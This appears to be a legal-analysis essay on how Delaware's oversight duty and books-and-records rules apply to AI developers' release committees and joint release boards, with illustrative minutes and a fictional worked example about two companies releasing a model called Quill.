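A fix for a security flaw should not wait for a meeting, so staff could release it at once and have the joint board review it within a few days. Because product teams would be tempted to describe ordinary updates as fixes, this exception should cover only changes that reduce a known risk and add no new abilities.

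#### Conflicts of interest

OpenAI's executives appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The members therefore depend on the people whose launches they review for their seats. However, the short terms also bring in staff with recent knowledge of the models.

Members of a joint board should disclose any bonus that depends on a launch and not vote on that launch. Barring everyone who owns company stock would go too far, because it would exclude most of the employees who understand the models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes new arrangements with outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, that have rules on conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and settling disputes. A joint board could adopt similar rules for members who move from one partner to the other.

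### Binding a board by contract

A joint board's power to stop a release depends on the contract that grants it, and Delaware law limits how far a contract can restrict a company's directors. Section 141(a) puts the board in charge of the company's affairs unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise.

In West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company (2024), Vice Chancellor Laster considered a contract that required an investment bank to get approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, before taking 18 kinds of action. These covered almost everything a board does. Laster held the vetoes invalid because they took over the board's role without a provision in the charter allowing this. He distinguished them from ordinary commercial terms, such as a loan agreement that forbids further borrowing, which restrict the company as part of a business deal rather than as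 a way of governing it.

In 2024, Delaware's legislature responded to the Moelis ruling with section 122(18), which lets a corporation promise its stockholders not to act without someone else's approval. The corporation must receive at least the consideration its board sets, and the contract cannot include anything that would be unlawful in a charter. In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the stockholder had sued too late. It did not decide whether the vetoes were valid, but the new statute makes that question much less important.

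The statute would let OpenAI bind itself to the joint board's decision, but it does not govern promises that Microsoft, a Washington corporation, makes to OpenAI. OpenAI probably does not need the statute, because it can make joint approval a condition of Microsoft's licence to use its models. Laster did not object to commercial terms of that kind.

The contract should allow the joint board to stop a release but never to compel one. In Paramount v. QVC (1994), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a contract is unenforceable to the extent that it requires directors to act against their fiduciary duties. If OpenAI promised to launch every model the joint board approved, and its directors then learned of a new danger, they might have to choose between breaking the contract and neglecting their duty. The contract should say that each company's directors can always hold back or withdraw their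 company's products.

The companies could put the joint board's veto in OpenAI's charter instead. A charter veto would be harder to undo, but it might make the joint board's members personally liable. Under Section 141(a), when a charter gives a board's powers to other people, those people also take on the corresponding duties. A Microsoft engineer with a veto under OpenAI's charter might therefore owe OpenAI a director's duties when using it. No court has applied this rule to a release committee. Stockholders might welcome having someone else to hold responsible, but qualified engineers might refuse to serve.

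### Competition law

Competitors who agree to hold back a product may violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US ban on agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. European law has a similar ban. A safety motive is not a complete defence. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

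A joint board is easier to defend if it reviews only models the partners share and applies technical criteria written in advance. Its members should not discuss prices, customers or launch dates for unrelated products. A company that decides on its own to hold back its model, as OpenAI appears to have done with GPT-6.1 Astra, does not have this problem, because section 1 applies only to agreements.

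## Keeping minutes and records

A stockholder who suspects that directors ignored warnings about a dangerous model usually has little evidence. Under settled Delaware law, a derivative complaint must support its claim of demand futility with specific facts, and courts normally allow no discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over its documents, until the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. The stockholder therefore needs company papers before suing, and the main way to get them is a books-and-records demand under section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute. Suing first can defeat that demand. In *Michael O'Neill v. Summit Materials, Inc*, the Delaware Court of Chancery refused an inspection to a stockholder who had already sued over the same alleged wrongdoing.

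Missing records can harm directors' defense as much as damaging ones. In Hughes v. Hu, the Kandi case, the company had agreed that it had no more documents to produce. Vice Chancellor Laster held that if an event would normally have left a document and the company produced none, the stockholder was entitled to the inference that the event never happened. A release committee that discusses a failed test but keeps no record may have to defend itself as if the discussion never took place.

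### What stockholders can inspect since 2025

Delaware's legislature narrowed section 220 in March 2025. The changes apply to demands made after 17 February 2025, according to Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025). A stockholder must make a written demand under oath, in good faith and for a proper purpose, and ask only for records specifically related to that purpose. If the company refuses or does not answer within five business days, the stockholder can sue for access.

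Investigating wrongdoing is a proper purpose for inspecting company records if the stockholder has a "credible basis" for suspecting it, which is the lowest burden of proof in Delaware law. The Delaware Supreme Court held in March 2026 that sufficiently reliable hearsay can supply that basis (A&O Shearman, *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules*, 2026). Careful press reports about a skipped safety review might therefore be enough to start an inspection.

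A stockholder who meets these conditions can normally see nine kinds of record, which Wright (2025) lists in *Robert F. Moran v. Unation, Inc*:

1. the certificate of incorporation
2. the bylaws
3. minutes of stockholder meetings and stockholders' written consents, for three years
4. communications to stockholders generally, for three years
5. minutes of the board and its committees, and records of their actions
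6. materials that the board or a committee received in connection with its actions
7. annual financial statements, for three years
8. contracts with stockholders under section 122(18)
9. directors' and officers' independence questionnaires

The statute sets no time limit for board minutes, but Magistrate Wright of the Court of Chancery limited the stockholder in that case to three years of minutes because the suspected misconduct had begun in about 2023.

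If a company has no minutes of a board or board committee meeting, the court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent", as far as the stockholder's purpose requires. Unation had allegedly kept its chief executive from seeing basic company papers, and it did not defend the case. Wright inferred that some of the papers might not exist. He defined an equivalent as one or more documents from which a reasonable reader would learn substantially the same things. By that definition, the chat log of a board meeting without minutes could qualify.

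Other records are harder to get. The stockholder must have a "compelling need" for them and offer clear and convincing evidence that they are essential to the investigation or valuation. When the law passed, Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) asked whether this exception would make the general limit on records ineffective. So far it has not. According to *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026), one magistrate ordered the production of some extra records for valuing shares, but stockholders investigating wrongdoing have had less success.

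In *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc* (Mitchell, 2026), stockholders questioned the $12.3 billion sale of a payroll software company. The company's account of the sale differed from its board minutes, and the directors had kept no separate minutes of their private sessions. Magistrate Mitchell found a credible basis for an investigation but refused access to informal messages about the chief executive's future job. Eight days later, in *Thomas Keesling v. World Class Health, Inc* (Mitchell, 2026), she ordered a health care company to produce investor presentations that its sole director had considered, but not those he had never received. She also refused access to emails and texts and required the company to certify any instance in which no board records existed.

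These are magistrates' reports, which a higher judge of the court can review, so they are weaker authority than a Supreme Court ruling. In June 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a refusal to order The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, to produce directors' emails, according to Law360's *Del. Justices Back Trade Desk In Nevada Records Fight*. But that case arose under the old statute, as Morris James (2026) notes.

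The new rules suit a company whose board makes the important decisions, but they leave gaps at an AI developer. A management committee's minutes are outside the nine categories unless someone gives them to the directors. Category six covers materials connected with "actions taken", so a company could argue that it excludes a safety report the directors read and ignored, although that is the document a stockholder most needs. The stockholder could reply that this shows a compelling need for the report.

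The minutes of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are also hard to reach because they are the foundation's records. The for-profit's stockholders could probably inspect only the papers that reached the for-profit's own directors.

Some stockholders may also have waived their inspection rights, and Delaware enforces a clear waiver given knowingly and voluntarily. Mitchell refused to enforce one against Keesling, a consultant who had signed a standard stock option agreement without a lawyer or any negotiation. Employees who hold shares in AI companies could make the same argument, but a venture capital fund with its own lawyers probably could not.

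### How Boeing's papers helped its directors

The stockholders who sued over the door plug quoted warnings from Boeing's board papers, but Zurn read the papers and found managers' responses beside the warnings. A June 2022 report on debris left in aircraft described a "Gold Coin" programme, in which staff hid objects on aircraft to see whether inspectors found them. Papers about faulty fuselages also covered repair stations and a quality plan for the supplier. The presentation that listed staffing and quality as risks to 737 MAX production also recorded the decision to postpone the target.

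The papers also showed that the Aerospace Safety Committee met within a day of the accident and twice more in the following week, and that it planned for some of its members to join an inspection of the factory. Those records would have made it hard to argue that the committee existed in name only, though they could not prove what directors knew before the accident.

Zurn could read beyond the quotations because the complaint cited the documents, and neither side disputed that she could check whether it described them accurately. Companies can now secure this in advance under the amended section 220, by requiring that everything they produce become part of any complaint the stockholder files on the subject, according to Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella (2025). Zeberkiewicz helped draft the amendments. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*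 (2025) predicts that this will be especially useful to companies fighting oversight claims. It helps only if the documents record the directors' response, because a judge will see only the warning if directors read it in a slide deck and answered it by phone.

### What a release committee should record

Delaware law does not specify what a release committee's minutes must contain. These suggestions are inferences from what judges have looked for in cases from other industries.

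| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The model and its exact version | Test results for one version may not hold for another |
| Tests run, and tests skipped or shortened, with reasons | A skipped test may break the company's safety framework, and so the law |
| Results beside the thresholds | Directors can see how close the model came |
| Objections, who made them and the answers | Shows that the committee weighed the warning |
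| The decision, who made it and any conditions | Settles who had authority and what they allowed |
| Follow-up tasks, each with a name and a date | Lets directors check that staff did the work |
| What went to the board, and when | Establishes what directors knew |

The committee should also keep the papers its members read and note when they received them. It should write the minutes within a few days of each meeting, because minutes that a lawyer drafts after an accident will not be convincing.

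### Two versions of the same minutes

Suppose a release committee meets to consider an invented model called Heron 3. Its minutes could read:

> The committee met to review Heron 3. Staff gave an update and reported that testing had gone well. After a full discussion, the committee approved the release subject to appropriate follow-up.

Or they could read:

> The committee met on 14 April from 2.00 to 3.25 pm. The heads of safety (chair), security and product attended, as did the general counsel. All had received the test report on 11 April. The committee reviewed Heron 3, build 412. Staff had tested this build for help with biological weapons and for harmful replies to users at risk of suicide. They had tested only an older build, 398, for unauthorised actions when the model uses outside tools. Build 412 scored 31 percent on the biology test; extra safeguards apply from 40 percent. It gave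 harmful replies in 4 of 1,000 simulated conversations; the company's limit is 5. The head of security opposed any release until staff had repeated the tool tests. The other three members thought that releasing the model without tools would avoid the risk, and the committee voted three to one to do so. The head of safety will repeat the tool tests on build 412 by 28 April, and the committee will decide about tools on 30 April. The chair will send these minutes and the test report to the directors' safety committee today.

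The first version proves little more than that a meeting took place. "Testing had gone well" leaves out that staff had not repeated some tests, and nobody could check whether "appropriate follow-up" had happened. If Heron 3 later did harm, a stockholder could argue that the committee never asked about the unrepeated tests, and nothing in the minutes would contradict that.

In the second version, the members knew about the gap, heard an objection and chose a restriction that addressed it. A court would probably treat that as a business judgment even if the restriction was inadequate. The minutes would also help stockholders if the company switched on the tools in May without repeating the tests, because they prove that the committee knew the tests were outstanding. Some lawyers prefer brief minutes for that reason, but the brief version protects a company only by hiding what its committee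 knew, and it leaves no record that a careful committee took care.

### Records of a joint release board

#### Who owns them and who can see them

Public sources don't show which company kept the Deployment Safety Board's files. If only one company holds them, the other's directors may be unable to prove what their own staff reported, especially once the partners have become competitors. The contract should give each company a complete copy and the right to keep it after the partnership ends. The joint board should also approve a single set of minutes. The Dayforce stockholders established a credible basis partly by using two accounts of the same events, and conflicting minutes from two companies could have the same effect.

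The minutes of a joint release board, like those of a management committee, probably fall outside the nine categories until directors receive them. OpenAI's stockholders could then ask for OpenAI's copy but not Microsoft's. If Microsoft's consent rights came from a section 122(18) contract, the stockholders could inspect that contract too.

Microsoft's stockholders would have to use Washington's inspection statute, which follows the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many states have adopted. Wright found that Delaware's new conditions for a demand to inspect records are nearly identical to the Model Act's. Washington judges could still take a different view of emails.

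#### Legal privilege

A company can normally keep confidential communications with its lawyers secret if their purpose is legal advice. It usually loses that privilege by showing the advice to an outsider, including a partner company. Delaware makes an exception when lawyers for different clients share advice on a matter of common interest, but its courts have looked for a shared legal interest and have been reluctant to protect a mainly commercial one. The exception might cover two companies answering the same regulator, but probably not two companies deciding when to launch a product.

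Legal advice should stay out of the joint board's papers. If a member needs to know whether a release would break SB 53, each company's lawyers can advise its own members separately, and the joint minutes can record that they did. Test results do not become privileged just because a lawyer attended the meeting. Privilege has limits even within one company. In a 2014 case about alleged bribery at Walmart's Mexican business, the Delaware Supreme Court let stockholders inspect some privileged papers because they had shown good cause.

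#### Security details

A test report may explain how to get past a model's safeguards. Section 220 lets a company impose reasonable confidentiality conditions (Faegre Drinker, 2025) and remove passages not specifically related to the stockholder's purpose. The statute does not clearly let a company remove a relevant passage because it is dangerous. It is safer to put the technical method in a restricted annex and describe the weakness and its severity in the minutes. Directors could then understand the risk without receiving instructions for an attack.

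Companies may want further limits on how stockholders use the documents they inspect. The Delaware Supreme Court heard argument in September 2026 on whether Amazon may limit a stockholder's use of inspected documents to Delaware lawsuits, according to Law360's *Amazon, Investor Clash Over Del. Forum Limits On Records*.

#### Decisions in chat messages

Staff at two companies will often settle urgent questions in a shared chat. Blank Rome's *Delaware 'Books and Records' Law Is Keeping up with Tech* explains that in a 2019 case involving the software company Palantir, the Delaware Supreme Court held that stockholders could inspect emails and texts where necessary, although a company that kept formal records had some protection. The 2025 amendments make it much harder for stockholders to get such messages. The rule on functional equivalents of missing minutes probably would not reach a joint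 board's chats either, because it covers only the minutes of stockholders, boards and board committees.

Deciding in chat is still risky. If a lawsuit survives dismissal, the plaintiffs can obtain the messages through ordinary discovery, and regulators can also demand them. Deleting messages once a lawsuit is likely can be worse than handing them over. In a 2024 case about the drug company Bioverativ, Laster made a director's defence harder to prove after the director and his investment fund had failed to preserve text messages. A joint board should copy any decision made in chat into its minutes within a day, with the reasons, and both companies should switch off automatic deletion for that channel.

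### When good minutes hide poor oversight

Critics can fairly object that a company's lawyers write its minutes and know what judges look for. A committee could approve every model without real scrutiny while its secretary recorded thoughtful questions and firm deadlines. The 2025 amendments strengthen this objection because shareholders now mostly cannot get the emails that might reveal the lack of scrutiny until their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss.

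Judges can test minutes against other evidence. In NCP v. Odfjell, which the Chancellor decided on the same day as Dayforce, directors disagreed about whether they had discussed a subject at a meeting. The court compared the agenda, slides and minutes, and noted that the meeting had lasted two days, so the board was unlikely to have skipped a whole section. Renck (2026), in *Another "Minute About Minutes"*, advises boards to treat the whole package of meeting documents as possible evidence. A meeting's length can also count against directors. In the Kandi case, Laster doubted that the audit committee could have done all the work its minutes described in meetings of less than an hour.

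The most useful check on a release committee would be whether anything changed after it met. Conditions it set should appear in the software, tests it ordered repeated should have dated results, and a model it delayed should have a later launch date. A judge should be suspicious if the committee received a 200-page report an hour before voting, if its minutes use the same wording for every model, or if nobody ever followed up on a deadline. Safety staff's complaints and regulators' findings can also contradict the minutes, and stockholders may learn of them without inspecting the company's records.

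These checks work best after discovery. Before then, a judge need not accept a stockholder's description of events if the company's papers contradict it. A stockholder facing polished minutes will therefore often need evidence from outside the company, such as a former employee's account, a regulator's report or testimony from another trial.

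## What a lawsuit must prove and what it can recover

Judges dismiss most oversight suits, and insurers usually pay to settle the rest, so few reach trial. A stockholder who found a damning report through a books-and-records demand would still have to establish a right to sue, overcome the board's authority to decide whether the company sues, prove that the directors acted in bad faith and show that their bad faith caused the company to lose money.

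### Who can sue, and for how long

A stockholder who brings a derivative suit must have owned shares when the alleged wrong happened and must keep them while the case lasts. Investors who first bought Anthropic's shares when it went public in November 2026 could therefore sue over later releases but probably not over earlier ones. They have few other ways to influence the board because, as Kate Jackson (2026) points out in *What is the solution to corporate imperialism?*, they will never vote for a director.

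Private companies have fewer stockholders, and those stockholders have reasons not to sue. Employees may fear for their careers, and venture funds want to protect the company's value until they can sell. But one willing stockholder is enough, and Blue Bell was a private company when Jack Marchand sued its directors. Public companies attract suits more easily. In November 2026 a stockholder accused the board of Alphabet, Google's parent, of ignoring red flags about AI, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. That suit concerns the legal risk from allegedly misusing creative works, images and voiceprints to train models, rather than the danger of the models themselves.

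Delay can also end a claim. Delaware courts normally allow three years to sue for breach of fiduciary duty. That period can be paused while the facts are hidden, but only until a reasonable stockholder would have had cause to investigate. Press coverage that helps a stockholder justify a books-and-records demand could therefore also end the pause. A stockholder who wanted to sue over OpenAI's June 2026 preview of GPT-5.6 would probably have until mid-2029. Releases before OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation are harder to sue over, because its investors then held interests in a limited liability company, and Delaware lets such companies waive fiduciary duties altogether.

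### Musk v. Altman

In May 2026, jurors in Elon Musk's $150 billion suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case, as Tabios reports. The jurors had heard testimony about skipped safety reviews, but they never had to decide whether Altman had misled anyone about a review, so the verdict neither helps nor hurts an oversight claim based on the same events.

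Musk sued over OpenAI's charitable mission as a co-founder and early donor, not on the company's behalf as a stockholder, so he did not have to show demand futility. The testimony about releases mattered mainly as evidence of whether OpenAI's leaders had followed that mission and whether Altman was honest. In an oversight suit, the same testimony would be used to show what the directors knew and what they did about it.

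### Getting past the board

An oversight claim belongs to the company, so its board normally decides whether to sue. Rule 23.1 of the Court of Chancery requires a stockholder either to ask the board first or to give specific reasons why asking would be futile. Stockholders seldom ask, because Delaware courts treat the request as a concession that the board can judge it fairly.

The Delaware Supreme Court set out the current test for demand futility in United Food v. Zuckerberg (2021), a case about Facebook's abandoned plan to issue a new class of shares. For each director, the judge asks whether the director:

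1. received a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct;
2. faces a substantial likelihood of liability on the claim; or
3. lacks independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability.

If the answer to any of these is yes for at least half the directors, the stockholder can sue without asking the board first. The directors who count are those in office when the suit begins. An AI developer that replaced most of its board after a disaster would therefore be much harder to sue.

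Judges assess each director's impartiality separately for each claim, so one director's ties can determine whether a claim survives. In 2018 the Court of Chancery dismissed the claims against Blue Bell's managers because Marchand, the plaintiff, had to raise doubt about the impartiality of eight directors and fell one short, according to Willkie (2019). The Delaware Supreme Court then decided that another director, who owed his career to the chief executive's family, was not independent, and the claims survived. Similar ties could matter at an AI developer whose directors have invested in the founder's other companies.

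Oversight suits usually depend on the directors' own likelihood of liability, so the judge must assess the strength of the case before discovery. In the 2026 Boeing case, the stockholders sued ten of the twelve directors. They also argued that the directors could not be impartial because a federal court in Virginia had allowed related securities claims against them to proceed. Vice Chancellor Zurn rejected that argument and dismissed the oversight claims, along with a claim over the directors' and officers' bonuses.

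Even after a court lets a stockholder's suit proceed, the board can appoint a special litigation committee of independent directors to take control of the case. Blue Bell's committee investigated and decided to pursue the claims itself. In 2024 it handed them back to the estate of Marchand, who had died in 2022 (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability*, 2026).

Bankruptcy removes the problem of demand futility, because the person managing the failed company's claims can bring them directly. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery allowed such an administrator to pursue oversight claims against former directors and officers of Teligent, a drug maker (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2025, *Rare Del. Oversight Ruling Sends Governance Wake-Up Call*). If a smaller AI developer collapsed after a harmful release, its directors might be in more danger from its bankruptcy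 administrator than from its stockholders.

### Carelessness, bad faith and the charter

Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a company's charter excuse careless directors from damages, even for gross negligence, as Kate Jackson explains in *Fewer shareholder rights means we need more fiduciary duties* (2026). The legislature passed it after the Delaware Supreme Court, in Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), held directors liable for approving the sale of their company too hastily.

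Charter clauses that excuse directors from damages for carelessness do not cover oversight failures, which Stone v. Ritter held to be breaches of the duty of loyalty. Stockholders therefore have to present what may be carelessness as bad faith. The clauses also make demand futility harder to show, because a claim that the charter excuses does not expose directors to a substantial likelihood of liability, as the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in the Zuckerberg case.

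Gross negligence is hard to distinguish from bad faith. Zurn wrote that gross negligence in corporate law means conduct "akin to recklessness", and a reckless person, like one acting in bad faith, knows about a danger and goes ahead. The difference is that a reckless director disregards a risk, while a director acting in bad faith disregards her duty. A director is reckless if she knows a model might be dangerous and takes the chance, but she acts in bad faith if she refuses to read the test results because they might stop the launch. Delaware judges have not applied this distinction to an AI release.

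Officers have less protection than directors. Since 2022 a charter has been able to excuse some senior officers too, but only from suits that stockholders bring in their own right, not from claims by the company or on its behalf, which include derivative suits. The McDonald's ruling requires bad faith for oversight claims, but an officer's own decision to release a model falls under the duty of care. Suppose a safety chief and the directors all approve a release without opening the test report. If that was gross negligence, the company might recover damages from the safety chief, while the charter would protect the directors. This is an inference from the statute. A stockholder would also face the demand futility problem that ended the case against Fairhurst.

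### Causation and damages

A plaintiff who proves bad faith must then prove that it caused the loss. Directors of an AI developer could argue that another test might not have revealed the danger, or that the board might have approved the model anyway with slightly stronger safeguards. If a criminal used the model to plan an attack, they could argue that the criminal would have gotten the same help from a competitor's model. That argument is stronger if other models could do the same things, and weaker if the developer had boasted that its model was far ahead.

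Damages cover only what the company lost, such as fines, settlements, legal costs and lost business. Cooley PubCo's *Caremark case survives challenge* (2021) reports that in the first Boeing case, Zurn acknowledged this might seem callous but wrote that corporate law recognises "another set of victims", the company and its stockholders.

Damages could therefore be tiny even after a terrible event. If someone used a model to make a poison that killed dozens of people, and the courts held the user alone responsible, the developer might pay little beyond its legal bills. Its directors could owe no more than that, however badly they had behaved. The directors might also argue that the release earned the company more than it cost. A model that hurt no one but embarrassed the developer's largest customers could lead to a larger claim.

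### The Meta case

The Meta case is the closest a court has come to deciding an oversight claim against the leaders of a large technology company. In 2012 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order requiring it to get users' permission before sharing their data. The public later learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the data of tens of millions of users without their consent. In 2019 the FTC fined the company $5 billion for violating the order.

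Pension funds and other stockholders alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, had led Facebook to break the order, and that the board had failed to monitor compliance. They also alleged that the directors had overpaid the FTC to spare Zuckerberg from personal liability, and that he had traded on inside information. The defendants denied all the allegations and said Facebook had strong data protections and that Cambridge Analytica had deceived it.

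The trial opened before Chancellor McCormick on 16 July 2025. Yehonatan Shiman writes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that this was perhaps the first time an oversight claim against a public company's directors had reached trial. The parties settled on the second of eight scheduled days, before Zuckerberg, Sandberg or the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel testified. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the settlement left the limits of oversight liability unresolved.

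The parties kept the sum secret for some months before disclosing that it was $190 million. The court had approved the settlement by early April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The stockholders had sought an estimated $7 billion, according to Insurance Journal, or $8 billion, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*, so the company recovered between 2 and 3 percent of the amount sought. The stockholders' lawyers planned to ask for up to 30 percent of the settlement plus $4.8 million in expenses, which would leave Meta about $128 million. Directors' insurance paid the full settlement, and nobody admitted wrongdoing.

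Meta also agreed to monitor privacy more strictly, make it harder to retaliate against employees who report privacy failures, tighten its insider trading policy and adopt a code of conduct for directors. These changes may be worth more than the money if Meta enforces them, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether it does.

The Meta case is more relevant to AI than its subject suggests, because the stockholders could cite an order addressed to the company. California is asking a court for an injunction against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. If that case ends in an order requiring particular controls, and OpenAI's directors later ignore reports that the controls are missing, stockholders could bring much the same claim. They would not have to persuade a judge that AI safety in general is a legal risk.

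### What settlements cost, and who pays

These are the largest settlements of recent oversight claims for which Bloomberg Law, Zurn and the other sources give figures:

| Company | What directors allegedly failed to oversee | When the parties settled | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Aircraft safety before two 737 MAX crashes | Two months after the judge refused to dismiss the case | $237.5 million |
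| Meta | Compliance with the FTC's privacy order | Second day of trial | $190 million |
| Cencora, a drug distributor | Suspiciously large opioid shipments | After the case survived dismissal | $111 million |

Boeing's directors settled before trial for more than Meta's directors did, probably because the claim against Boeing's was stronger. The settlement was still only about a tenth of the more than $2.2 billion in penalties and compensation that Boeing agreed to pay in its January 2021 deal with federal prosecutors.

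Lawyers generally read Delaware law as forbidding a company to reimburse directors for what they pay in a derivative suit, since the company would be returning money it had just recovered. The company can, however, buy them insurance. Policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing only once a court has made a final finding of it. Directors therefore have a strong reason to settle before judgment, which preserves coverage they might lose if the court ruled against them. In *Outside Director Liability*, Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) found that outside directors of public companies very rarely pay anything from their own pockets.

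Blue Bell's directors went to trial in February 2026 without directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, as Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) explains. Someone joining the board of a young AI company should ask about its D&O policy, including whether it excludes claims over AI.

### Other ways to sue

People harmed by an AI model need other routes to compensation. Families suing over chatbots can recover damages themselves, and attorneys general can seek penalties and court orders, as California is doing. Neither has to show demand futility, and neither normally has to prove what a director knew.

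On 12 November 2026 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

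A suit under California's Unfair Competition Law tries to prevent a catastrophe, whereas a stockholder bringing an oversight suit usually has nothing to recover until the company has lost money. But since 2004 private plaintiffs under that law have had to show that they lost money or property themselves. The California Supreme Court eased that rule in 2023 for organisations that divert staff and resources to fight a practice, which may help nonprofits. They would still have to persuade a judge to forbid work that the legislature chose to regulate through SB 53, and courts will probably be reluctant to do that.

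### Whether the duty changes conduct

In *Oversizing Caremark*, Shiman (2025) analysed every Delaware oversight case since the doctrine began and concluded that courts rarely impose liability, but that fear of it has changed how boards work. Shiman argues that directors and their lawyers greatly overestimate the danger of the duty of oversight, and returned to the argument in a September 2026 blog post, "How Caremark Has Become Oversized".

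Some commentary exaggerates the duty. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian (2026), in *Nvidia board’s idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*, warned that directors of the chip maker Nvidia risked a suit over reports that a customer in Singapore had helped China evade export limits. Nvidia said its review had found no evidence of this. Sonnenfeld and Tian wrote that boards must watch for dangers themselves even when the risks are "unforeseeable or unanticipated". Delaware law requires much less, since directors cannot consciously ignore an unforeseeable risk. Still, they asked Nvidia's directors whether the review reported to independent directors or to management, which is also a good question for a board that depends on a release committee.

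The duty probably has more influence than a count of judgments suggests. The three settlements in the table totaled more than $500 million, with no finding of liability. According to Roy Shapira's *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025), an oversight suit now follows nearly every corporate fiasco. Claire Hill, in *What Should Caremark Encompass?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes much of the doctrine's force as "soft", working through norms and pressure from stockholders and others. Even insured directors can face years of litigation and days of testimony. Shiman accepts that boards have changed, so this dispute is largely about whether courts have given them good reason to change.

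It is harder to show that the changes prevent harm. A door plug blew off a Boeing plane despite the oversight system that the company's settlement had created, but nobody knows how many other faults that system caught.

Ebrahim (2025), writing about cybersecurity, has the opposite worry, that a stronger duty would make directors personally liable for taking business risks and in effect abolish the business judgment rule. Zurn's dismissal of the 2026 Boeing case makes this less likely. At an AI developer, the duty will probably produce more reports and fuller minutes without stopping many releases, because directors protect themselves by showing they considered a danger, and the law seldom requires them to avoid it.

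According to *Splitting Caremark's Atom* (2026), courts require a legal violation because the oversight duty exists partly to make companies obey the law and partly to protect investors from bad managers. The article recommends separating the two aims. That might help stockholders after a disastrous but lawful AI release, although courts applying a duty meant to protect investors would presumably still measure the disaster by investors' losses.

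The Blue Bell case may provide better evidence of what the duty can do. The trial ended in late March 2026, and no ruling was public by early December. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) considered a win for the directors highly probable, but reported that their testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the court. If the directors lose, they may have to pay some of the damages themselves, which would frighten other directors more than any insurer-funded settlement.

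## A worked example: one release, two sets of records

The companies Marlow and Tessel and the events below are fictional. The Delaware rules used here are mostly settled, unlike the Washington rules, but every prediction about a lawsuit is an inference.

### The companies and the review

Marlow is a Delaware public benefit corporation that develops AI models in California. Its revenue last year was $3 billion, so SB 53 requires it to follow its own safety framework. Tessel, a Washington corporation, sells Marlow's new model, Quill, inside its own assistant. Both companies are publicly traded. Each has eight directors and a charter that excuses them from damages as far as state law allows.

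Under Marlow's framework, a model crosses the cyberattack threshold if it breaks into a well-defended test network, without human help, in more than 2 of 20 attempts. Marlow must then add safeguards, repeat the test and get a joint release board's written approval before anyone outside the two companies uses the model.

Tessel's assistant remembers its users and talks with them about their lives. It therefore counts as a companion chatbot under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law lets a company offer such a chatbot only if the company maintains and implements a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The protocol must refer users to crisis services and include reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from encouraging self-harm. Tessel has a protocol, but wrote it for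 an older model.

Marlow's three members of the joint board are one of its directors, a testing engineer and its safety chief, who is an officer. Tessel's three are a specialist in user safety and its heads of product and security, who are both officers.

| Date | What happens | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 4 March 2027 | The joint board starts its review | A written charter requires each company's members to report to their own directors' safety committee | There is no charter, and neither company's directors have arranged any reports on AI safety |
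| Day 5, 8 March | Quill breaks into the test network in 6 of 20 attempts | Both directors' committees hear within 24 hours, and Marlow starts adding safeguards | The members discuss the result and tell nobody |
| Day 12, 15 March | Testers find that Quill encourages self-harm in 14 of 400 simulated conversations with distressed users | Tessel's committee orders a fix and a new test | Tessel's head of product promises to look into it |
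| Day 20, 23 March | Tessel asks to launch early in New Zealand | The joint board refuses and gives written reasons | Marlow's safety chief agrees by phone, and Tessel launches the next day |
| Day 30, 2 April | Tessel releases Quill in the United States | New tests show 1 break-in in 20 attempts and 1 harmful reply in 400. The joint board approves in writing, on condition that Quill cannot run programs unsupervised and that Tessel counts harmful conversations weekly | Nobody has repeated either test. The engineer and the user-safety specialist object, but the minutes record only that the joint board approved |
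| Day 58, 30 April | Tessel has received five complaints about self-harm | Tessel's committee sees the complaints and orders a stricter filter | The complaints stay with customer support |
| Day 90, 1 June | A criminal has used Quill to attack hospital computers, and 60 patients suffer serious injuries. Nine distressed users in Washington have harmed themselves | Marlow tells the authorities within 24 hours | Marlow tells California after 22 days |

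In record A, the criminal gets past the safeguards with a trick nobody had tested. Both companies pay large settlements in both records, so each has losses that a derivative suit could recover.

### The answers

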